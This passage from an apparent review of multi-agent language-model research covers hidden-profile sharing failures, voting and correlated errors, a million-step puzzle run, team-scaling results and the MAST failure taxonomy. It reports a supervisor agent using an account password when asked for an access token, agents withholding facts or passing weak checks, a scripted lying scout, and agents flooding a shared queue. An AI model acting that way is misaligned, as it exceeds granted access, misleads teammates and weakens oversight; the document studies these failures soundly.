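The agents could clearly use the facts once they had them, so the main failure was in sharing them. Li and colleagues say this happened because the agents don't reason about what others might know but haven't said. The prompt's instruction to keep each reply to one or two sentences may also have contributed, since it leaves room for a private fact but discourages an agent from listing everything it knows. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), which studies how a group's memory selects facts, likewise finds that in natural discussion the main bottleneck comes before the memory stage.

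Larger groups gained less from discussion, which raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. Part of this difference comes from the task design, since the instructions for generating tasks made every private fact necessary. If each fact is shared 80% of the time, all of them are shared in 51% of groups of three but only 21% of groups of seven. Every group size except four also had only five to seven tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

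The models in HiddenBench date mostly from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test of newer Claude models. Groups of four chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, with 400 episodes per model. An episode counted as a success if a majority of the group voted for the better option. Single agents with all the facts succeeded close to 100% of the time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of episodes, and groups running on the other models in 17% to 36%. Four agents voting by coin toss would reach a majority for the better option in 31% of episodes, so the other models did worse than chance or only slightly better.

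Anthropic concludes that groups of more intelligent models perform better, whereas Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted group performance. Both could be true, because Anthropic compared models from one family and Li and colleagues compared four families. Mythos 5's score shows that language models can largely overcome the problem, but its groups still failed in about 15% of episodes that a single agent with all the facts would almost always have got right. Designers who can show one agent all the facts should therefore have a good reason for splitting them.

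### A scout who lies

Members of a hidden profile group need to believe facts that only one of them reports. In a companion experiment, Anthropic tested a case where such trust is harmful. A listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, such as a route's speed. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that affect the decision, and nobody warns the listener. The scouts' reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts an honest report.

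Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules. One averages all the reports, and the other ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy on the routing decisions, while Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models closed more of the gap between the accuracy of trusting every scout and the accuracy of knowing which one lies.

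No single level of trust suits both experiments. Let $w$ be the weight an agent gives to a claim from only one other source. Facts that the agent knows itself or hears from two sources have weight 1. In the supplier example, once everyone has spoken, each agent gives Beta $2+3w$ points and Alpha 3, so it correctly chooses Beta only if $w$ is above 1/3.

Now suppose that a listener knows that route B takes 25 minutes. Two honest scouts report that route A takes 20 minutes, and the liar reports 80. The listener's estimate for route A is

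$$\frac{20+20+80w}{2+w},$$

which is below 25 only if $w$ is below 2/11, or about 0.18. Any agent trusting enough to choose the right supplier would therefore take the wrong route.

An agent could tell the two cases apart by checking whether other sources contradict a claim. Nobody contradicts the private facts about Beta, but two scouts contradict the liar. The agent could accept claims that nobody else can confirm and reject those that others contradict. This works only if the sources overlap, because nobody can contradict a liar who is the only one to see a route. In that case, the agent would need other evidence, such as the scout's past record. Anthropic points out that people rely on institutions to help them decide whom to believe. Courts, for example, discount testimony from witnesses with a stake in the case but protect a lone witness. Agents usually have no court to appeal to and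 no reputation to lose.

Defences against Byzantine agents can make hidden profiles harder to solve. A geometric median limits the influence of a lone outlier, whether that agent is lying or is the only one that has read the security audit. Language models may also favour facts that many agents hold, even without such a rule. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, the model that made the decision followed labels showing how many agents held each fact. These counts can overstate the evidence, since four agents that have read the same brochure have only one piece of evidence between them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies 1,913 recorded runs in which agents agreed too early. In more than half of these, they treated one another's agreement as evidence or agreed because the others had.

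### When agents know that their information differs

The HiddenBench agents were not told that their facts differed, but knowing this is not enough if agents have no workable way to combine their facts. In the calendar task of Chu and colleagues, every agent knew that it could see only its own calendar, yet ordinary discussion mostly failed. For Qwen-Plus, the structured record of slots alone raised success from 13.5% to 40%, and adding the fixed sequence of steps raised it to 63.5%. For GPT-5-nano, the record alone raised success only from 1% to 2%, and adding the sequence raised it to 42%.

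Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, measured the cost of splitting information separately from the effect of discussion. Their 180 tasks ask agents with a shared reward to plan a menu or divide up work. On the work tasks, they compared three arrangements. The table gives the average reward as a percentage of the best possible:

| Model | Split facts, with discussion | All facts, one agent | All facts, with discussion |
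|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

When agents discussed the task, they scored 5 to 34 points lower if the facts were split among them than if each agent had all the facts. With all the facts, agents that discussed the task scored 4 to 21 points higher than a single agent. For GLM-4.7, the two effects almost cancelled out, so a designer who compared only the team with split facts and the single agent would have wrongly concluded that splitting the facts did no harm.

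Wang and colleagues attribute the gains from discussion to agents reflecting and correcting errors. But the single agent had to decide in one round, and the researchers had switched off the models' internal reasoning. Some of the gains may therefore come from the group having more time to work on the problem.

Splitting evidence between agents also lowers performance more when the information is harder to put into a message. In menu tasks where each agent had exact numbers, pairs running on GPT-5.1 earned 95.6% of the best reward, almost the same as a single agent with all the information (96.7%). When the agents instead had partial verbal descriptions of the guests' tastes, the pairs earned 56.0% and the single agent earned 90.7%.

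An agent may also have to decide whom to ask. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model delegated each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds and stay with it, even when it was the worse one. Such early results are weak evidence of which peer is better, since after one question to each, the worse peer is ahead 20% of the time and tied half the time.

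In a harder test, ten agents running on Qwen2.5-7B each held part of the material needed to answer a question, mixed with irrelevant passages. Prompting agents to balance new contacts against familiar ones worked less well than choosing peers at random. Choi and colleagues got better results from a program that picks the peer $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\theta_a^{\top}x_a+\alpha\sqrt{x_a^{\top}A_a^{-1}x_a}.$$

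Here $x_a$ describes the possible exchange, including how much the peer's answer differs from the agent's own. The first term predicts how useful the exchange will be. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, weighted by $\alpha$, which is large when the agent has little experience with that peer in similar situations, as recorded in $A_a$. The program learns from feedback on the quality of the answers, which deployed teams often lack. However, what it learned from one set of questions also helped on another set without further feedback.

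Language models sometimes choose well whom to contact. Chu and colleagues tested teams that collect resources on a grid, where each agent sees only its surroundings. With Qwen-Plus, sending messages to random teammates worked no better than sending none. Letting agents decide whether to send a message, and to whom, raised the score from about 53 to 60 out of 100. Agents on a grid may have clues about who needs a message, whereas Choi and colleagues moved the relevant passages between agents from one question to the next.

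### Asking for the facts or requiring them

The simplest remedy is to tell agents to share what they know. On the three hand-written HiddenBench tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 23.3% by default. Telling agents in the prompt that they had different information raised it to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Agents given all the facts reached 73.3%, so the better prompt closed slightly less than half the gap. Using software to put each agent's facts into its first message is more dependable than asking agents to share them, and on the 18 tasks it brought accuracy above 92% for both models tested.

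Adding discussion rounds or an adversarial agent is a less reliable remedy. GPT-4.1 did no better after 20 rounds than after 15. When Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to be adversarial, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. A designer would have to retest the adversarial agent after every change of model.

Full disclosure may be impossible if the facts are confidential or fill thousands of pages. Li and colleagues tested a procedure for such cases that requires less sharing. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the currently favoured option may be wrong. The agents then summarise the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before they vote. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

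These gains probably overstate what a designer should expect. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55% on the full benchmark without any special procedure, so 17.3% is an unusually low starting point. Shared facts in HiddenBench also always favour a wrong option, which gives an advantage to any procedure that casts doubt on the favourite. In ordinary decisions, the favourite is often right. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* shows why this matters by redistributing the same facts among agents. Memories that select rare facts and memories that select relevant facts each fail in some of these arrangements, because neither follows the overall balance of evidence. A fair test of a disclosure procedure would therefore include cases where the shared facts point to the right answer.

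Sharing more information may not be enough to improve decisions in human groups either. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* cites an experiment by Alsobay and others in which a language model moderated human groups. The model got them to share more information, but their final decisions did not improve.

### Tracking beliefs explicitly

Babu and colleagues use agents' beliefs to steer the discussion. After every message, each agent reports a probability for each possible answer. A controller measures how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree and whether the last message added anything new. It then either asks the agent whose beliefs differ most from the average to challenge the leading answer or explain a disagreement, or asks the agent that has spoken least to supply a fact. In tests with 12 models on tasks like those in HiddenBench, Babu and colleagues report better decisions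 with this method than with fixed or unstructured discussion.

Some hidden profiles are hard to detect from disagreement among the agents. In the supplier example, all four agents start with the same three-to-two count, so none stands out. The controller could find the private facts only by asking agents that had said little. The controller also relies on agents to report their beliefs accurately, but they may publicly support a decision that contradicts their private judgement. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) offers a way to measure this mismatch by recording each agent's decision before it sees the others' comments.

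Babu and colleagues add a statistical guarantee that limits how far the controller's request is likely to fall short of the best available one, as measured by the controller's own score. That score does not measure how often the group is right. Checking a request against the limit takes a lot of work, because the system has to try every alternative and collect every agent's new beliefs each time.

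Another approach takes the calculation of beliefs away from the language model. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, tested it on a single agent facing two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two matching readings, the probability of being right is

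$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}\approx 97\%,$$

and opening the door is worth about 6.7 points, so the agent should listen again before it acts.

GPT-4o chose the safe door in 38 of 40 runs when a separate program calculated these probabilities and showed it only the result, and in 32 when it saw only the latest reading. A version that kept a written summary of its beliefs also chose the safe door in 32 runs, but it always opened a door on its first turn, so it never had a second reading to add. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether written beliefs can work. The program's advantage is also uncertain, because the same set-up succeeded in only 21 of 25 runs in a further test. On a larger task with 64 possible states, the differences in reward were too small to distinguish from chance.

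The program needs a correct model of how readings depend on the true state, and the agent has to act on the program's result. Wang and colleagues gave agents a solver that computes the best plan from an agent's current beliefs, and found that agents may not follow it. On the work tasks, GPT-5.1's final decision never matched the solver's last answer. The model earned 76% of the best possible reward, while the solver's answers would have earned 97%.

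In a hidden-profile task, better calculation can help only after agents have disclosed their facts. Disclosure alone raised GPT-4.1 groups in HiddenBench from 3.7% to 92.6%, so a perfect belief tracker could have added at most another 7.4 points on those tasks.

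## When every step can fail: chains, votes and supervisors

An agent that has every fact it needs can still make a mistake, and in a long task one mistake may spoil the result. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. The probability that all 100 steps succeed is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps, it is 0.004%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the probability rises to 90% for 100 steps, but only to 37% for 1,000.

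The calculation assumes that nobody repairs an earlier mistake, but a coding agent that runs its tests may notice a bug and fix it. If the agents catch and fix nine out of ten of their mistakes, the 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. The most dangerous mistakes are therefore those with no visible signs, such as a wrong figure passed to an agent that cannot check it.

### What voting adds

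Designers can also have several agents attempt the same step and let the majority decide. If three agents each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, at least two of them err with probability

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028.$$

The majority is therefore wrong at most 2.8% of the time, or at most 0.9% with five agents. In the 100-step task, a vote among three agents at every step lowers the error rate per step from 1% to 0.03% and raises the chance of success from 37% to 97%.

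The agents have to vote at every step. If three agents each work through all 100 steps and compare only their final results, at least two of them are right 30% of the time, compared with 37% for one agent alone. A majority of three improves on a single agent only if each agent is right more than half the time.

Voting also depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose in half of all cases something makes the agents succeed or fail together, such as an ambiguous sentence they all read the same way. Each agent still errs 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong in ½ × 10% + ½ × 2.8% = 6.4% of cases. Extra agents reduce only the second term, so no number of agents can bring the error rate below 5%. In the 100-step task, the same assumption limits the chance of success to 61%, however many agents vote.

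Errors can coincide even if the agents never communicate and nothing misleads them all at once, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each agent errs half the time on one case in five and never on the rest, for an average error rate of 10%. A majority vote of three agents also errs half the time on the hard cases, so its error rate is 10% too. If each agent instead errs 60% of the time on one case in six, its average error rate is still 10%, but the majority's rises to 10.8%.

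A designer needs to know how often two agents fail on the same case. If two agents each err on 10% of cases independently, both fail on 1%. If a shared cause makes them succeed or fail together on half the cases, and they remain independent on the rest, both fail on 5.5%.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the software company Lyzr, shows how much can depend on this assumption. In its calculations, five agents with a 5% error rate reach a combined error rate of about 0.1%, and adding agents up to a total of 13 meets the industrial "Six Sigma" standard of 3.4 defects per million. The paper states independence as an assumption and also analyses what happens when it is relaxed. Its justification for the assumption is that each agent gets a different random seed and sampling temperature (the temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice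 of words). But changing the seed alters only the random part of an answer. If just 1% of cases have a cause that all the agents share, the error rate cannot fall below 500 per million, almost 150 times the standard.

Patel and colleagues also report that their system made three business applications 14,700 times more reliable. Dividing the assumed error rate of 5% by the standard of 3.4 errors per million gives the same number, so the figure may reflect those two values more than a count of failures. To confirm an error rate of 3.4 per million with 95% confidence, a company would have to check almost 900,000 actions without finding an error.

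### A million steps without an error

The strongest evidence for redundancy comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with $D$ disks takes at least $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, language models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

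Meyerson and colleagues had each agent make a single move. The agent received a strategy for the puzzle, the position of the disks and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the resulting position. A program discarded any reply that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) and requested another. The program collected replies until one answer had three more votes than any other, then gave the new position to the next agent.

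To see why a lead of three is enough, suppose each reply is correct with probability $p$ and all wrong replies agree, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer $k$ votes ahead, and swap every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ votes ahead. The original contains $k$ more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of $r^k$, where $r=p/(1-p)$. This holds for every such pair, so the correct answer wins with probability

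$$\frac{r^k}{1+r^k}.$$

The chance of completing $s$ steps without an error is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power $s$. If one reply in 1,000 is wrong, a lone agent at each step has practically no chance of getting a million moves right. If agents instead vote at each step until one answer leads by two votes, the chance is 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. A lead of four would give the same 99.9% chance for a billion moves, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

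The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. It ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers chose it because, given its price and error rate, they expected it to be the cheapest of the proprietary models they compared.

Splitting the task into single moves was as important as the voting. If each agent had to produce a long series of moves, two replies would rarely match, and the program would need far more replies. Meyerson and colleagues show that assigning $m$ moves to each agent multiplies the expected cost by about $1/p^{m-1}$, where $p$ is the reliability per move. When $p$ is 99%, the factor is 2.7 for 100 moves and about 23,000 for 1,000.

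The puzzle also had advantages that most tasks lack. The prompt contained a strategy that always works, and the next agent could see everything else it needed from the position of the disks. Under that strategy, each step had one correct answer, so a program could count votes by looking for replies that matched exactly. The researchers could also calculate the correct moves in advance, which let them measure the error rate before they paid for the full run. The agents therefore had complete and accurate information, and the experiment tested only whether they could act on it reliably.

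Meyerson and colleagues did this to separate executing a plan from finding one, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. The result is a poor guide to tasks such as drafting a contract, where two good drafts never match word for word and the next agent may need to know why someone chose a clause. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model could also make mistakes.

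### Errors that voting cannot remove

The formula for the million-step run assumes that votes are independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps and found no step that went wrong both times. This is weak evidence, because at an error rate of one in 1,000 steps, the first run would contain only about ten errors. Even though none recurred, the chance of an error recurring could still be as high as 26%, whereas independence implies 0.1%.

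The full run was a better test, and it showed that some errors did coincide. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the researchers counted long replies, and higher still when they also used a program to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of reply reduced it. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, probably because the model's reasoning had become confused. They were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it removed some repeated errors that could have outvoted a correct answer. Even then, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

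Voting works only if the correct answer is the most likely one at every step, and high average accuracy does not guarantee this. Suppose that in one position the model finds the correct move only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. If the winning move needs a lead of three votes, voting selects the correct move 23% of the time. With a required lead of ten, it does so less than 2% of the time. Extra votes therefore make failure at that step more likely, and a single such step would probably have spoiled the whole run.

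Software engineers met the same problem decades ago, when they tried to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program, written separately by programmers at two universities from the same specification. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers have to allow for shared failures when they calculate how much voting helps, not that voting is useless.

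Language models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. In data from one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

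The 60% figure measures how often two models vote for the same wrong answer when both fail on a question, not how often both fail. Patel and colleagues use models from several companies, which probably removes some shared causes of error. But upgrading every agent to a better model may leave errors that are rarer and also harder to outvote.

### Copies that choose alike

Copies of one model often make the same choices even when there is no correct answer. Anthropic gives several examples from its experiments with Claude models. In an early run of an experiment where a group of agents had to build a game, 18 of 30 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Agents that could write a story about anything repeatedly titled it "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group was asked to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light,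 or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

None of these choices was a mistake in itself, but they cause trouble when agents need to differ. For example, two branches cannot have the same name, and a group learns more by trying ten ideas than by trying two. They also give a designer who relies on votes reason for caution, because agreement between copies may show only what the model tends to produce.

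Agents that make similar choices can also exhaust a shared resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. This might give one agent an advantage, but together the agents flooded the system. In one run, it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply lowered their rewards.

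These are examples, not measured rates. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, and adds that this depends on their prompts and on how readily the model cooperates.

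An ordinary program can solve the simpler cases by giving every agent a different name or task. For the queue, it could make each agent wait a random time before trying again, as computers on a shared network do. The program should choose that time, since copies of a model trying to choose at random may again make the same choice.

### What the scaling study measured

Voting is only one way to organise a team. The current version of the scaling study by Kim and colleagues covers 260 configurations, which combine nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the single agent and the four kinds of team that the introduction described. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the most recent include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table compares two kinds of team with a single agent on all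 six benchmarks:

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

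The changes are relative, so −70.0% means success fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all team types and all six benchmarks was −0.3%. The results for software repair and terminal commands are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

Recorded runs help explain the extremes. In the planning game, an agent can make an item in three moves: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did something necessary, and the messages used part of the team's budget. In financial analysis, agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

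In this study, the program that collected the independent agents' answers joined them together without comparing them or taking a majority. An independent team therefore ran several agents without any mechanism for correcting errors, so its results are not evidence against voting.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the study's finding that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, while centralised teams limited this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produced during each run. The figures are not ratios of failed tasks, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, independent teams 63.0% (a ratio of 1.18) and centralised teams 53.7% (a ratio of 1.01).

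Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model, the task and several measurements of coordination. On configurations not used for fitting, it explained 37% of the variation in success ($R^2=0.373$). A much simpler formula, which uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. The coordination measurements therefore added about one percentage point, while the result had a standard deviation of 17 points across the parts of the data used for testing.

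The full formula was better at ranking architectures. It identified the best one for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for formulas based only on capability. However, those configurations came from the same six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues left out an entire benchmark, the formula predicted its success rates poorly, so a designer with a new kind of task should treat its rankings as a starting point for tests.

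The study's best-known rule of thumb is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In the formula, the main effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040-0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate on a standardised scale. The effect turns negative at $P=0.17$, which corresponds to about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be much lower or higher. The −0.236 is also uncertain. When Kim and colleagues allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, they could describe it only as a directional pattern.

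The rule fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software repair and terminal commands. It is more useful as a warning against adding agents when one already does well than as a reason to add them when one does badly. Single agents succeeded on only 34.4% of the terminal tasks, yet centralised teams did 19.2% worse.

### A faulty agent in different structures

Teams whose members check one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents in the scaling study. However, centralised teams did not complete more tasks, succeeding 46.3% of the time overall, compared with 46.6% for single agents. Checking also made their runs much longer, with an average of 27.7 turns compared with 7.2 for single agents.

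Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested supervision more directly by making one member of a team faulty. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. They compared three team structures: a chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next; a flat group, in which all agents talk to each other; and a hierarchy, in which one agent directs others that also talk to each other. The hierarchy lost the least performance. Adding an agent to inspect and correct messages also repaired much of the damage.

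A supervisor helps only with the errors it can recognise. In the 100-step task, a supervisor that catches 90% of the workers' mistakes raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%. If the supervisor overlooks half of those mistakes because it would make them too, and catches 90% of the rest, the error rate per step is 0.55% and the chance of success is only 58%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models that judge other models' answers favour models similar to themselves, which is a reason to expect this problem. Where the task allows it, a check that doesn't depend on a language model, such as running the code, avoids this weakness.

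Stronger workers may also matter more than a stronger supervisor. On the web-research benchmark, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models within centralised teams. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weak supervisor did better than teams with the reverse.

The supervisor can fail too, which may stop the whole team. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, tested what happens when agents randomly miss steps. AOrchestra, a system that sends every result through one coordinator, lost more than half its score when each agent missed one step in five. A hierarchy can therefore protect a team from a bad worker but still leave it dependent on one agent that no other agent can replace.

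The alternative in that paper, ScaleMAS, has no coordinator. Agents publish finished pieces of work in a shared datastore, where others can search for and cite them. No agent waits for another, and published work remains available after its author has gone. On a set of theorem-proving problems, eight agents that were each absent from four steps in five solved 22%, while a single agent with the same absences solved 2%.

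Qi and colleagues also added an agent that returned only error messages. On a task of finding contradictions in software documentation, seven healthy agents scored 19.4% with or without it. A rival system, DeLM, whose agents all read one shared context, fell below 1%. That drop was small in absolute terms, because DeLM never scored above 7% on this task even when every agent was healthy. The researchers think that errors during DeLM's initial division of the task may explain part of the drop.

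ScaleMAS can easily survive an agent that returns only error messages, because that agent publishes nothing for the others to read. An agent that publishes convincing but false results would be a harder test. ScaleMAS ranks search results partly by how often other agents have cited them, which usually helped. In web research, 85% of the most-cited fifth of messages contributed to a correct answer, compared with 29% of the least-cited fifth. But citations measure how much other agents rely on a message, not whether it is true. If copies of one model all find the same false claim convincing, they may cite it and make it easier for more agents to find by raising its search ranking.

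## What recorded runs of agent teams show

Researchers can plant a fault in a team, such as a scout agent that gives false reports or a missed step, and measure the damage. Recorded runs of ordinary teams show which faults occur on their own. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected such records, called traces, and sorted the failures into a taxonomy named MAST.

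### Building the taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues began with 150 traces from five multi-agent frameworks. Two of the frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with each agent playing a role such as programmer or tester. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and six experts read them without a preset list of failures. They named each kind of failure as they found it, compared it with earlier cases, and stopped when further traces revealed no new kinds. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this work.

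Three annotators then tested whether they would label the same trace alike. In each of three rounds, they labelled five traces separately, discussed every disagreement and revised the definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the annotators agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. That is high, but it rests on at most 15 traces and on people who had worked out the definitions together. On traces from two further systems, with the definitions fixed, kappa was 0.79, which is probably a better guide to how the taxonomy works on new systems.

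OpenAI's o1, a language model, then labelled a larger set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. (An earlier abstract of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* gives just over 1,000.) In a test against human labels, o1 agreed 94% of the time. Most failures are absent from most runs, so two labellers guessing at the same rates would agree about 74% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.77. The model missed 23% of the failures that humans had found, and 17% of the failures it reported were not in the human labels.

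### Fourteen failure modes

The seven frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, although they faced different benchmarks. MAST divides the failures into three groups:

| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the agent's role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
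| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking little or nothing | 8.2% |
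| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

One run can have several labels, and the shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the labels rather than of the runs. Runs with weak models get more labels. CodeLlama-7b, a small open model, accounts for 200 of the runs and averaged about seven failure modes in each, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B averaged 2.5 on the same two frameworks. The shares therefore depend on which models are in the sample.

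### The premise behind each failure

Withheld information violates the assumption that an agent will receive the facts it needs from whoever has them. In one run, an agent operating a phone app had the required username format but did not send it to the supervising agent, which did not request it. The logins kept failing, and so the task failed. Hidden profile groups also fail because members do not share information that others need.

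An agent that loses the conversation history can return to an approach that has already failed. While repairing a bug, one team found that a code library was missing and switched to another, but later went back to the missing one. A design that relies on an earlier message works only if agents can still see that message when they need it.

Relying on agents to ask for clarification assumes that they can tell when they are missing information. When an agent needed an access token for a music service, the supervisor looked up the account's password and used that instead. Letting an agent end the work likewise assumes that it can tell when the work is complete. In ChatDev, the agent playing chief product officer sometimes closed a discussion before the team had dealt with all the constraints.

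Weak verification does not check the property that matters. ChatDev wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review but did not enforce the rules of chess. In a mathematics task, an agent had to work out a missing quiz score from an average of 70. It counted ten quizzes instead of nine and answered 130, although none of the other scores was above 100.

Acting against one's own reasoning is the failure label closest to an execution error. In one run, an agent worked out how to fix a bug but sent the planner only the location of the code. This failure is hard to distinguish from withholding information. In another run on the same framework, an agent thought of a possible fix and did not pass it on, and Cemri and colleagues labelled that withheld information. Acting against one's own reasoning accounts for 13.2% of failures and withheld information for 0.85%, so unshared facts may cause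 far more than 0.85% of failures.

Different models can also label the same run differently. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a team replied that its tools could not determine the country a question asked for. One model classed this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that each system needs categories drawn from its own traces, because a general list cannot reflect the system's tools, roles and subject. However, MAST was still a strong baseline in its experiments.

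Independent confirmation of the MAST shares is hard to find. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives figures for its own runs that match them almost exactly, but these figures were probably carried over from MAST and should not count as a replication.

### One run from first error to wrong answer

Cemri and colleagues print a short run in which agents review each other's solutions to a math problem. The agents have to work out how much longer a painter needs to finish 12 rooms if each room takes 7 hours and 5 are already painted.

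1. The first agent correctly calculates that the remaining 7 rooms take 49 hours. It then subtracts the 35 hours already worked and answers 14.
2. It receives another agent's full solution, which subtracts 35 from 84 and correctly answers 49.
3. It approves the other agent's steps but objects to the subtraction. The correct calculation, it writes, is 84 − 35 = 49, not 84 − (7 × 5) = 49. These are the same calculation. It rates its confidence in this feedback at 10 out of 10.
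4. It refers to the other agents' correct solutions and feedback, and again answers 14.

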